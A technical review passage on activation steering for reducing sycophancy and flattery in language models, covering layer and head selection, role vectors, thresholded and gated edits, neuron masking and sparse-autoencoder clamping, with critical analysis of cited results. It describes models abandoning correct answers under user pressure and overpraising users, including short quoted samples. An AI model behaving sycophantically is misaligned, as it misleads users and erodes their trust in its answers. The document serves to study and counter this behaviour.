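Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used an explicit rule to choose the layer. They gave three small open models questions with two possible answers, one of which agreed with the user's stated opinion. At each layer they added and subtracted the sycophancy direction at three strengths, and measured how far the odds of the agreeing answer moved. They discarded any setting that cut the total probability of the two valid answers to less than half its normal value. Among the remaining settings, the odds moved over the widest range, counting both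 directions, at layer 15 in SmolLM3 3B, 13 in OLMo 3 7B and 12 in Tülu 3 8B.

They then steered at those layers while the models replied freely to 20 prompts expressing plausible but misguided beliefs. A language model scored each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 100:

| Model | Direction subtracted | No edit | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
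| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

Only OLMo's decrease, 11.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, is clearly larger than the noise. The other two decreases were 6.2 and 5.2 points, with standard errors of 4.2 and 3.3. The selection rule may be partly responsible, because it scores a layer as highly for increasing sycophancy as for reducing it. Ranking layers by the decrease alone would be better for an operator who only wants suppression.

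Some researchers edit several layers at once. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), for example, adds a sycophancy vector at layer 20 and at the layers on either side. Additions accumulate, so if the trait direction is similar in all three layers, subtracting one copy at each removes about three copies in total. With ACE, by contrast, the second reset removes only what the layer in between has added back after the first.

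### The whole stream or a few heads

The attention part of a layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens in its own pattern, and the layer adds all their outputs to the residual stream. Editing one head changes only that head's output, while editing the residual stream changes the sum of everything that earlier parts of the network have added.

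*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, EACL 2026) compared these options. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B answered questions from TruthfulQA, and the user then replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

Linear classifiers could detect this behaviour in many places. In Gemma, they reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% on MLP outputs around layer 10. Among the attention heads, only a small group, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. The researchers then steered by activation addition, using each classifier's weights as the direction. The table shows the share of correct answers that the models abandoned:

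| Edit | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Classifier direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Classifier direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Classifier direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The result is convincing for Llama but not for Gemma. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without the edit and 31 of 90 with it. For Llama, the same reasoning gives 44 of 85 without the edit and 21 of 84 with it. On questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, editing Llama's heads lowered the rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, about the same as with the instruction alone (58.3%).

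High classifier accuracy therefore did not reliably predict where steering would work, possibly because weights that are good for measuring a trait are not necessarily good for changing it. LEACE measures the trait with one vector and moves activations along another, the difference in means. Genadi and colleagues used the classifier's weights for both, so steering in the residual stream may have worked poorly because of the direction they used rather than the location.

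A second study makes that explanation less likely, at least for personality traits. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used the difference in means at every location, and a few heads still gave the best results. They identified the heads by measuring how much each one contributed to the trait direction in its layer's total attention output. In each model, the same three heads stood out for all six traits studied, including sycophancy, humour and passion. All three were in layer 20 in Qwen2.5 7B and in layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B.

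Izawa and colleagues were mainly concerned with incoherence, because strong steering can produce rambling or broken text that standard tests may miss. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. The researchers therefore had a language model score both the trait and the coherence of each reply, and compared how much control each location allowed while coherence stayed at 80 out of 100 or higher. They tested both strengthening and weakening each trait, for 12 comparisons per model. Adding the vector at the three heads gave the best result in 11 of the 12 on Qwen and 9 of the 12 on Llama.

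All three exceptions on Llama involved strengthening a harmful trait, so the heads were always the best place for suppression in that model. However, the models in the suppression tests were following instructions to display the trait, and a model told to be sycophantic may differ internally from one that flatters without being told to. The pattern was less clear in two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, where several layers contained such heads.

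Both studies concern agreement at least as much as praise, and an edit can change one without the other. After Genadi and colleagues edited Gemma's heads, it still opened its reply to a challenge about dinosaurs with "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies," but then repeated the correct answer. *Beacon* (2025) reports almost the reverse, that steering removed much of the openly emotional agreement but left hedged, conflict-avoiding agreement in place. That comparison is based on only 15 errors before steering and 11 after.

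ACE could also be applied to a single head, using that head's average outputs with and without the trait, though neither study includes this experiment. It would then reset only that head's contribution. If a token's praise level is 0.8, and the head adds 0.3 more than it normally does in a plain reply, the reset would lower the level to 0.5.

### The tokens

Yang and colleagues applied the edit at every token of the prompt and the reply, as Marshall and colleagues did with refusal. Izawa and colleagues applied it only in the reply. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* applies it at the last token of the prompt and at each token of the reply.

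Editing only the reply may not suppress the trait, because later layers can still use attention to retrieve information from the unedited prompt, such as a statement that the user is a famous professor. Editing the prompt too prevents this, but it also changes how the model represents the request. If a user wants help with a wedding toast, for example, the edit may remove the information that the speech should be full of praise.

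For ACE, the averages should come from the same kind of tokens that the edit will change. Praise can appear anywhere in a reply, so averages taken over reply tokens are probably safer than averages taken at the end of the prompt.

### Vectors borrowed from roles

The vector can come from something other than examples of the trait. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, reduced sycophancy using existing vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. The vectors come from a library released with *The Assistant Axis* (2026). Each is the difference between a model's average activation in a role and its average as the default assistant, rescaled to length 1.

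The researchers compared these vectors with a purpose-built one, the difference in means between sycophantic and honest answers in about 2,000 pairs. They added each vector to the residual stream at every token, at layer 22 of 46 in Gemma 2 27B and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3 32B. The test had 300 philosophy questions, each with two answers and a user who favoured one. They asked each question with the answers in both orders, because Gemma picked option A 93% of the time.

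The main measure was the logarithm of the odds that the model would choose the user's answer. On average, the three role vectors reduced it 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did on Gemma, and 98% as much on Qwen. The Skeptic vector lowered Gemma's actual rate of agreement, initially 59.7%, by 9.6 percentage points, and the purpose-built vector lowered it by 8.9.

The 98% is less impressive because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy on Qwen. They lowered the log-odds by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that, so the average random vector had between a third and a half of the roles' effect. The purpose-built vector had the same problem. On Gemma, random vectors lowered the log-odds by only 0.15, and the roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that, which is better evidence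 that the directions themselves mattered.

The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built vector, with cosines between −0.17 and 0.17, so very different directions can reduce the same behaviour. Role names did not reliably predict the vectors' effects. Vectors for agreeable roles, such as Peacekeeper, did not reliably increase sycophancy. Two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy on Gemma when added but on Qwen when subtracted.

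A Skeptic vector could make a model dispute everything, so Kelkar and colleagues tested Qwen on eight true claims and eight false ones. Qwen gave the correct fact in all 16 cases with either the Skeptic or the Judge vector, as it did without steering, though a test of 16 simple claims can rule out only an extreme tendency to disagree.

*No Matter Who You Are* (2026) also steers with features related to how directly a text addresses its reader, rather than with sycophancy itself. Subtracting them reduced sycophancy consistently in models trained to follow instructions, but not in base models, which have had only the initial training on text. Random features had no such effect. Vectors built for other purposes might save work on boasting, which has no vector of its own, but these results suggest testing both signs and a set of random directions before assuming that a role's name describes its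 vector's effect.

### The strength

Kelkar and colleagues multiplied the role vectors by 2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen because activations at the chosen layers differ greatly in size. These multipliers apply only to a particular model and layer. Yang and colleagues instead express strength in standard deviations of the activations along the direction, and ACE uses the distance between the two averages.

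Even with better units, the response to an edit can be unpredictable. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Gemma 2 9B. Without an edit, the model endorsed the user's wrong answer on 61.0% of questions about language tasks. With activation addition, the rate was 51.7% at strength 80, 86.6% at 120 and 64.6% at 180. An operator who tried only strength 80 would conclude that adding the vector reduces sycophancy.

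Their alternative, PCA-guided Activation Scaling (PAS), multiplies parts of the activation instead of adding to it. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Chen and colleagues applied it to the differences between 200 pairs of activations, one from a prompt ending in the user's preferred answer and one from a prompt ending in the model's own. They kept the top 100 or 150 directions. The edit is

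$$v' = m + \beta^2\,S(v - m) + \beta\,\big[(v - m) - S(v - m)\big]$$

where $S$ projects onto those directions and $m$ is a fixed point. At $\beta$ = 1 nothing changes. At $\beta$ = 1.5, the part inside the chosen directions becomes 2.25 times as large and the rest 1.5 times as large.

This is an affine map, but it scales activations rather than resetting them. Two activations with different amounts of a trait still have different amounts afterwards, and at $\beta$ = 1.5 the difference is larger. The formula doesn't determine whether a given $\beta$ raises or lowers sycophancy. Chen and colleagues found by experiment that values above 1 lowered it.

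They tested PAS on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets. With each method at its best setting, PAS lowered sycophancy by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.2 for activation addition and 13.4 for showing the model examples of resisting pressure. PAS had a larger advantage in predictability. The Spearman correlation between strength and honesty, which is 1 if honesty always rises with strength, averaged 0.92 for PAS, −0.12 for activation addition and 0.46 for the examples. The correlation for PAS depended heavily on the layer, and fell to 0.18 with a less suitable one.

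It is unclear why PAS works. The researchers subtract the average difference between the pairs before finding the main directions, and that average is the difference in means, apart from its sign. The remaining variation between pairs may have more to do with the questions than with sycophancy. The paper also defines $m$ as this average difference rather than as an average activation, so typical activations may lie far from the fixed point. If so, PAS enlarges nearly the whole residual stream. Each layer rescales the stream before using it, so a larger stream mainly reduces the relative influence of what later layers add, which could account for some of the effect. The reported comparisons include several pairs of exponents but not uniform scaling, which would have tested this explanation.

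Models may also differ in how much sycophancy an edit can remove. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), steering lowered sycophancy in all 30 configurations, usually by more where the initial rate was higher (a correlation of 0.75). Most configurations ended with rates in a fairly narrow range. If steering can't lower sycophancy below that range, a stronger edit will mostly add side effects.

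### Editing only above a threshold

An edit that is always on changes replies that never showed the trait. The alternative is to measure each activation and leave it alone unless its level exceeds a threshold $\tau$. For ACE, this gives

$$v' = \begin{cases} v + (\alpha - \alpha(v))\,r & \text{if } \alpha(v) > \tau \\ v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha(v)$ is the current level and $\alpha$ is the target, as before. If the target equals the threshold, the edit is a cap, which lowers high levels to $\tau$ and changes nothing else.

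Suppose plain replies average (2, 1) and flattering ones (5, 5), so that $r$ = (3, 4). A flattering reply has the activation (2, 6), at level 0.8, and a neutral answer to a factual question has (5, 0), at level 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the edits compare as follows:

| Edit | Flattering reply | Level | Neutral reply | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 6) | 0.8 | (5, 0) | 0.2 |
| Always subtract $0.8r$ | (−0.4, 2.8) | 0 | (2.6, −3.2) | −0.6 |
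| ACE, always on, $\alpha$ = 0 | (−0.4, 2.8) | 0 | (4.4, −0.8) | 0 |
| ACE above 0.5, $\alpha$ = 0 | (−0.4, 2.8) | 0 | (5, 0) | 0.2 |
| Cap at 0.5 | (1.1, 4.8) | 0.5 | (5, 0) | 0.2 |

The first three edits have the same effect on the flattering reply, but only the threshold edit leaves the neutral reply unchanged. However, because it resets the flattering reply to 0, that reply ends up below the neutral one. A cap keeps the two in order, although a cap of 0.5 leaves the flattering reply halfway between the two averages. A lower cap, near the top of the normal range for plain replies, would remove more of the flattery while still leaving most neutral replies unchanged.

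*The Assistant Axis* uses this kind of cap on a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other roles. It sets the threshold at a percentile of recorded activations. For Qwen3 32B, it compares how many combinations of percentile and layer range affect harmful replies and general ability. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), capping makes models substantially less likely to drift into harmful personas.

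Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested the version that resets to a separate target. They wanted more honesty and compassion, so their edit raises the trait level of tokens below the threshold. The direction and the threshold come from a linear classifier trained on 50 scenarios per trait, and the target is the trait-present average plus a chosen number of standard deviations. For the tokens it changes, this is a true affine reset. A second version reflects the level across the threshold, which in the flattery example would take 0.8 to 0.2. Each token it changes moves in proportion to its distance from the threshold.

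The researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to undo this by steering. On Llama, all the methods, including plain activation addition, worked at suitable layers, with honesty scores reaching about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores about 71 to 78. The methods differed in their side effects. Always-on addition damaged general ability the most and made the model repeat itself in long conversations, while both thresholded methods caused much less repetition. The reset reduced general ability in one case, when steering Llama towards honesty.

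A threshold chosen from whole replies can give wrong results on single tokens, because they vary more than averages do. Suppose the tokens of a neutral reply have normally distributed levels with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the edit would change about 16% of the tokens in a reply that contains no flattery. Herbster and colleagues checked for this and found that single tokens with and without the traits they studied still separated well. Anyone editing praise would need to make the same check.

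A more basic limitation is that a threshold can separate two behaviors only if their activations have different components along the chosen direction. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that using a difference-in-means direction to suppress sycophancy also reduced agreement with correct statements. Activations for sycophantic and correct agreement lay in different regions but had equal components along that direction, so no threshold on it could suppress one and spare the other. The operator would need a better direction or a separate signal for when to intervene.

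### A detector as the gate

Gated Activation Steering uses a separate signal. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, trained small detectors to examine the user's latest message, one for false claims and one for pressure to change an answer. Each outputs a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of an edit to selected attention heads:

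$$v' = v + k\,s\,\rho_t\,\sigma\,\hat{r}$$

Here $v$ is one head's output, $k$ is a strength tuned in advance, $s$ is the detector's output, and $\sigma$ is how much the head normally varies. The unit vector $\hat{r}$ points from replies that give in towards replies that stay with the evidence. The factor $\rho_t$ fades the edit out after the first few tokens of the reply. The edit adds an amount that depends on what the user wrote, whereas ACE's correction depends on how much of the trait the activation already contains.

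The test used 200 reconstructed patient records. After a model answered a question about a record, the user contradicted it in four increasingly forceful messages, for example by claiming that a doctor had verified the wrong answer. Three versions of the test, aimed at sycophancy, hallucination and both, produced 600 conversations per model. Without steering, MedGemma 1.5 4B gave in during 570 of them. With steering, it held out longer in 551 and gave in sooner in 12. Gemma 3 12B held out longer in 487 and gave in sooner in 48.

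On ordinary questions, the detectors' outputs stayed close to zero and the steered answers were almost identical to the originals. But Tripathi and colleagues compared the gated edit only with no edit. The same vectors might have worked equally well without a gate, so the experiment shows that the whole system resists pressure, but not how much the gate contributes.

The detectors also did not reliably distinguish pressure from legitimate correction. In 100 further conversations, the researchers inserted a wrong answer and had the user ask the model to check the record again. The pressure detector's output averaged about 0.5 in both models, and MedGemma's false-claim detector averaged 0.99, although the user was right. The models still recovered well, with only two cases in which MedGemma rejected information that was in the record.

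The design would need changes to work on flattery. A model can overpraise a user who applies no pressure and only shares an essay and asks for an opinion, so the detector would have to recognise occasions for flattery instead of pressure. Fading the edit works when a model gives in to pressure, because an opening such as "You are right" largely determines the rest of the reply. But excessive praise can just as easily come in the last sentence, after the edit has faded.

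### ACE on personality traits

A limited search found no test of ACE on flattery, boasting or any other personality trait, though one may exist. The sycophancy results in this report come from adding vectors or, with PAS, from scaling activations. Siu and colleagues ran ACE, but not with sycophancy as the target. They also applied ACE to every token but contrastive activation addition only to tokens after the user's instruction, which complicates their comparison of methods.

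The closest substitute is the compassion experiment by Herbster and colleagues, since compassion is arguably a personality trait and their reset has the same form as ACE for the tokens it edits. But the experiment raised a trait that the model had been told to hide, whereas suppressing flattery means lowering one that appears unprompted. They also compared a thresholded reset with an always-on addition, so the reduction in side effects could come from leaving most tokens alone, from moving the others to a fixed level, or from both. Adding an always-on reset and a thresholded addition to the experiment would separate these explanations.

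## Masking neurons and sparse features

The edits described so far move an activation along a direction that can involve every coordinate. Another approach is to find the individual neurons that respond to a trait and switch them off. Neurons that respond to a personality trait usually respond to other things too, so switching them off usually affects more than the trait. Some researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which represent activations using units that tend to be easier to interpret than neurons.

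### What a mask does

Activation masking multiplies chosen neurons by zero and leaves the others unchanged. If $n$ is the list of neuron values in one MLP's hidden layer, the edit is

$$n' = M\,n, \qquad M = \mathrm{diag}(m_1, m_2, \ldots), \qquad m_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

The matrix $M$ has the ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so it is a projection. In fact, it is directional ablation along single coordinates:

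$$n' = n - \sum_{i\ \text{masked}} (n \cdot e_i)\,e_i$$

Here $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Masking a neuron removes its contribution to the residual stream.

Take an invented hidden layer with four neurons, whose values average (1, 2, 3, 1) in plain replies and (3, 4, 4, 1) in flattering ones. The trait direction is $r$ = (2, 2, 1, 0), so flattery raises the first three neurons, and the third by the least. An operator masks the first two. The table shows what happens to the two averages, with levels on ACE's scale:

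| Edit | Flattering average | Level | Plain average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 4, 1) | 1 | (1, 2, 3, 1) | 0 |
| Mask the first two neurons | (0, 0, 4, 1) | −0.56 | (0, 0, 3, 1) | −0.67 |
| Set the first two to their plain averages | (1, 2, 4, 1) | 0.11 | (1, 2, 3, 1) | 0 |
| ACE, $\alpha$ = 0 | (1, 2, 3, 1) | 0 | (1, 2, 3, 1) | 0 |

The mask leaves out the third neuron, whose activation still differs between flattering and plain replies. It also lowers both averages well below the plain level, because the masked neurons were not at zero in plain replies. Zero is a more natural setting for a neuron than for a residual-stream coordinate, since a neuron at zero adds nothing to the stream. But later layers may still depend on what the neuron normally adds.

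Replacing the masked neurons with their averages in plain replies solves that problem:

$$n' = M\,n + (I - M)\,\mu_-$$

The added constant makes the edit affine. If only one neuron responded to the trait, $r$ would point along a single coordinate, and this edit would be the same as ACE with $\alpha = 0$.

Both versions also delete anything else the masked neurons encode. Suppose the second neuron responds to arithmetic as well as flattery, so that one plain reply has the values (1, 1, 3, 1) and another, which contains a sum, has (1, 4, 3, 1). Either version makes the two sets of values identical. ACE reduces the distance between them from 3 to 2.24, so it removes some of the arithmetic difference along with the flattery but keeps most of it. ACE removes one dimension of variation, while a mask removes one for each neuron it covers, which in published edits ranges from about a thousand neurons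 to tens of thousands.

### Neurons for the Big Five traits

The best-known neuron edit for personality is NPTI, which Deng, Tang and colleagues introduced in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025). It covers the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

The researchers first wrote about 36,000 questions for each trait, such as whether the model would rather join a group fitness class or exercise alone at home. The model answered as an extraverted person and then as an introverted one. For each neuron, the researchers counted the share of generated tokens on which it fired, meaning that its value after the function $\sigma$ was above zero, and took the difference:

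$$\delta_i = \mathrm{Pr}_i^{+} - \mathrm{Pr}_i^{-}$$

If a neuron fired on 62% of tokens in extraverted answers and 45% in introverted ones, $\delta$ would be 0.17. A neuron counts as an extraversion neuron if $\delta$ is above 0.10 and as an introversion neuron if $\delta$ is below −0.10. This measure does not account for how strongly a neuron fires, so it would miss one that fires equally often in both kinds of answers but more strongly in extraverted ones.

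To make the model more extraverted, the method changes each neuron's value $n$ as follows:

$$n' = \begin{cases} \min(0,\ n) & \text{for introversion neurons} \\ n + \gamma\,a_{95}\,f(\delta) & \text{for extraversion neurons} \\ n & \text{for all others} \end{cases}$$

The first line is a one-sided mask, which sets positive values to zero and leaves negative values alone. The second line is activation addition for single neurons. The amount added depends on the strength $\gamma$, the neuron's 95th percentile $a_{95}$, and a weight $f$ that rises from 0 to 1 as the neuron's firing rates differ more. With $\gamma$ = 1.4, the neuron with $\delta$ = 0.17 gains 0.77 times its 95th percentile. To make the model more introverted, the operator swaps the first two lines.

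Suppressing a trait with NPTI therefore means silencing the neurons for that trait and boosting those for its opposite. Deng and colleagues varied the weighting, strength, layers and number of neurons, but they always combined the two steps, so their results don't show how much silencing alone would achieve.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B Instruct with about 90 new questions per trait. ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the requested end of the trait and from 1 to 5 on fluency. Each score in the table is the sum for the two ends, averaged over the five traits, so the maximum is 10.

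| Method | Trait score | Variance of trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI | 9.43 | 0.49 | 9.86 |
| Prompt with a detailed personality description | 9.43 | 0.83 | 9.92 |
| Prompt with one adjective | 8.39 | 0.96 | 9.94 |
| Activation addition at one layer (ActAdd) | 8.20 | 2.10 | 8.87 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 0.49 | 9.84 |

NPTI matched the detailed prompt on average and was more consistent. Five human judges, who ranked the answers to 200 questions, also rated the two almost equally, with average ranks of 2.27 for NPTI and 2.32 for the prompt (lower is better). NPTI was less effective on Mistral 7B, where the one-adjective prompt did better on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Because the trait score combines the results for strengthening and suppressing a trait, it can't show which of the two a method does better.

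The Big Five trait closest to flattery and boasting is agreeableness, whose six components include modesty, cooperation and sympathy. Lowering agreeableness to reduce flattery might therefore increase boasting, and it could also make the model rude. In a later study, a model edited towards low agreeableness answered a question about a workplace conflict with "Ugh, really?" and dismissed the matter as drama.

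### How much ability the edit costs

That later study, *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), argues that NPTI changes far too many neurons. It reports that NPTI finds an average of 21,223 neurons for the high end of a trait and 22,140 for the low end, and that each edit changes both groups. Together they make up about 9% of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B.

An edit this large can damage abilities unrelated to personality. For example, one of the edited neurons might also help the model track quantities. The edit changes the neuron's value at every token, including the tokens of a mathematics problem, and so changes what the MLP adds to the residual stream there. Later layers then receive a wrong signal about the quantities.

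Deng and colleagues found only small losses on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but Zheng and colleagues found very large losses when they reran NPTI on the same model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns show DPN-LE, which is Zheng and colleagues' own method, and a variant of it that gives the selected neurons different weights.

| GSM8K | NPTI, Deng and colleagues | NPTI, Zheng and colleagues | DPN-LE | DPN-LE, weighted |
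|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the edit | 77.9% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Average change, high end of traits | −1.0 | −16.0 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| Average change, low end of traits | −2.6 | −40.8 | −5.1 | −5.9 |
| Largest loss | −4.1 | −66.0 | −18.8 | −17.9 |

Edit strength may explain part of the conflict between the two NPTI columns. Zheng and colleagues used 1.4 for every trait, while Deng and colleagues chose a strength for each trait and tried only values from 0.4 to 0.9 for openness. The 66-point loss was for low openness, so it may come from an edit much stronger than its designers intended. But strength can't explain the 60-point loss for low extraversion, where the original tests included 1.4. Differences in how the two teams posed the problems could also matter. Until someone reproduces one set of figures, the loss from NPTI could be anywhere from negligible to severe.

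Zheng and colleagues suggest that losses are larger at the low end because the model has to inhibit traits it normally expresses. But their own method loses more at the high end, an average of 10.3 points compared with 5.1 at the low end.

### How DPN-LE selects neurons

DPN-LE stands for Dual Personality Neuron Localization and Editing. It begins with 1,000 prompts that describe a person high in the trait and 1,000 that describe a person low in it. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the neuron values at the last token, just before the answer. They then computed the difference in means, $s_i$, for each neuron and divided it by the neuron's typical spread to get Cohen's $d$:

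$$d_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{i,+}^2 + \sigma_{i,-}^2)/2}}$$

Here $\sigma_{i,+}$ and $\sigma_{i,-}$ are the standard deviations for the high and low prompts. A neuron qualifies if $|d| > 0.8$ and $|s_i|$ is in the top 0.5% for its layer. This leaves about 72 neurons in each of layers 12 to 31, or roughly 1,400 in all, compared with NPTI's 43,000.

The edit itself is simple. With $M$ now marking the selected neurons with ones, it is

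$$n' = n + \gamma\,M s$$

To lower the trait, the operator subtracts $\gamma\,Ms$ instead. The mask applies to the trait direction rather than to the activation, so the selected neurons shift by a fixed amount without being set to zero, and the rest stay the same. DPN-LE is therefore activation addition with most of the vector's entries removed.

The headline trait score is 9.11, close to the 9.43 for NPTI. Zheng and colleagues obtained 9.11 by choosing the best strength between 0.8 and 1.5 for each end of each trait, but they measured all losses of ability at 0.8, where the trait score was 8.02. The published figures therefore don't show how much ability the model loses when the score is 9.11. The smaller edit also didn't preserve more ability than NPTI on every test. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, unweighted DPN-LE lost 6.2 points at the high end and 8.2 at the low end, while NPTI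 lost 5.1 and 6.5. The weighted variant lost less than NPTI at both ends.

Selecting fewer neurons preserved fluency, but at the sparse end, lowering the strength seems to work as well as removing neurons. At strength 1, selecting the top 3% instead of the top 0.5% raised the trait score only from 8.59 to 8.68 and lowered fluency from 9.33 to 7.78, though selecting more neurons at the same strength also makes the push larger. Selecting the top 0.1% gave a trait score of 7.55 and a fluency of 9.90, about what the top 0.5% would give at a strength between 0.5 and 0.8. A comparison with the full vector $s$, at a strength chosen to give the same trait score, would show whether selecting neurons helps at all.

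### Are these neurons "trait neurons"?

*Beyond Static Personas* (2026), a study of how situations affect a model's personality, describes personality as a kind of knowledge "stored in specific neurons", a common view in this field. The quoted phrase could mean that the neurons respond to a trait and little else, or that the trait depends on those neurons and few others. The evidence for the first claim is weak, and there is even less support for the second.

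Zheng and colleagues' own counts are evidence against the first. In layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, between 21% and 41% of neurons pass the Cohen's $d$ threshold, depending on the trait. Together, the lists for the five traits have 20,675 entries, but the layer has 14,336 neurons, so many neurons must be on more than one list. In the corresponding layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the average neuron is on almost two of the five lists.

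The second criterion, which selects neurons that change a lot between high and low prompts, makes the lists shorter but not more specific. Neither criterion checks what else the neurons respond to, so a neuron that reacted strongly to extraversion, exclamation marks and computer code could pass both. Cohen's $d$ adds little once neurons have been selected by the size of the change. In the two noisiest cases, it removed only 1% to 4% of the neurons in the top 0.5%.

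The paper cites a plot of the activations as evidence that some neurons have several functions while others belong to one trait. Each point in that plot combines the values of all the neurons for one reply prompt, so an overlap between the two groups of points can't show which neurons the groups share. The drop in mathematics scores is better evidence of shared function. DPN-LE also caused such a drop, which suggests that its 1,400 neurons have other functions too.

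Deng and colleagues found that most of the neurons they selected were in deep layers, but that editing the middle layers had a particularly large effect on personality. A neuron's activity can therefore track a trait without contributing much to it. A later layer may just respond to what an earlier one added to the residual stream.

Work on sycophancy also suggests that the trait involves much of the network. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used 100 prompts that invite sycophancy to test the effect of switching off 16 MLPs in Qwen2.5 72B, one at a time. For 14 of them, this changed how strongly a group of attention heads signalled sycophancy. Some MLPs promoted agreement in the model's answers and others reduced it, so masking neurons in the wrong layer could make the model more sycophantic. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), which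 divides a model into regions it calls parcels, likewise describes sycophancy as a "distributed weakening of independent judgment". *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) selects units across several layers together for this reason, although it masks gradients during further training rather than activations.

A mask on MLP neurons also can't remove what attention heads write to the residual stream, and Genadi and colleagues got their best results by editing heads.

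"Trait-responsive neurons" would be a more accurate term than "trait neurons." Changing around 1,400 of them can alter how a model comes across, so they are useful for control. But the Big Five experiments don't show that these neurons stay mostly inactive in unrelated text or that masking them makes the trait disappear. A study would have to show both to justify calling them trait neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

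If neurons mix several concepts, it may help to describe the same activation in other units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations recorded from a language model. It converts each activation $v$ into a much longer list of numbers, $z$, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,v + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{v} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

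The entries of $z$ are called latents. Training favours accurate reconstruction with only a few latents active at a time. One SAE for Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 coordinates into 65,536 latents, of which about 91 are active on average. Each latent $j$ has its own direction $d_j$ in the residual stream. Because so few are active at once, a latent is more likely than a neuron to represent a single concept, but this isn't guaranteed.

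Clamping a latent means fixing its value, usually at zero. Since $\hat{v}$ is only an approximation, replacing $v$ with a new reconstruction would also discard whatever the SAE failed to capture. Researchers therefore add the reconstruction error, $v - \hat{v}$, back afterwards. The result simplifies to

$$v' = v + \sum_{j \in C} (\kappa_j - z_j)\,d_j$$

where $C$ is the set of clamped latents and $\kappa_j$ is the value chosen for each. This closely resembles ACE, which adds $(\alpha - \alpha(v))\,r$. The main difference is how the two measure the trait. ACE uses an affine function of the activation, which can be above or below its target, while a latent is exactly zero until the activation passes a threshold. Clamping an inactive latent to zero changes nothing, so the edit comes with a gate.

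Suppose a latent has the direction $d$ = (0.6, 0.8) and the value $z = \max(0,\ 0.6v_1 + 0.8v_2 - 3)$. For the activation (4, 3), $z$ is 1.8, and clamping it to zero gives (2.92, 1.56). For (2, 1), $z$ is already zero, so clamping leaves the activation unchanged. Here, clamping is the same as capping the activation's component along $d$ at 3. In a real SAE, the vector used to compute the latent's value can differ from the direction along which the latent changes the activation, and some designs use a different threshold rule.

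### Clamping latents for flattery

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, applied this to sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model wrote a neutral reply, then rewrote it in three increasingly sycophantic versions and three increasingly dismissive ones. The researchers kept only latents whose average activation never fell as the replies became more sycophantic, or never fell as they became more dismissive. A latent that matches the trait through several degrees should be less likely to reflect an accidental difference between two sets of replies.

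The test of the edit used 50 scenarios in which users describe themselves and ask a multiple-choice question that people like them would probably answer in a particular way. A language model judged whether each reply validated the user, avoided clear guidance, or accepted the user's framing without question. The score is the share of these three behaviors present, so lower is better.

| Method | Sycophancy score | Spread |
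|---|---|---|
| Clamping, best version | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Clamping, four other versions | 0.42–0.48 | 0.16–0.24 |
| Subtracting along the selected latents, five versions | 0.37–0.42 | 0.20–0.26 |
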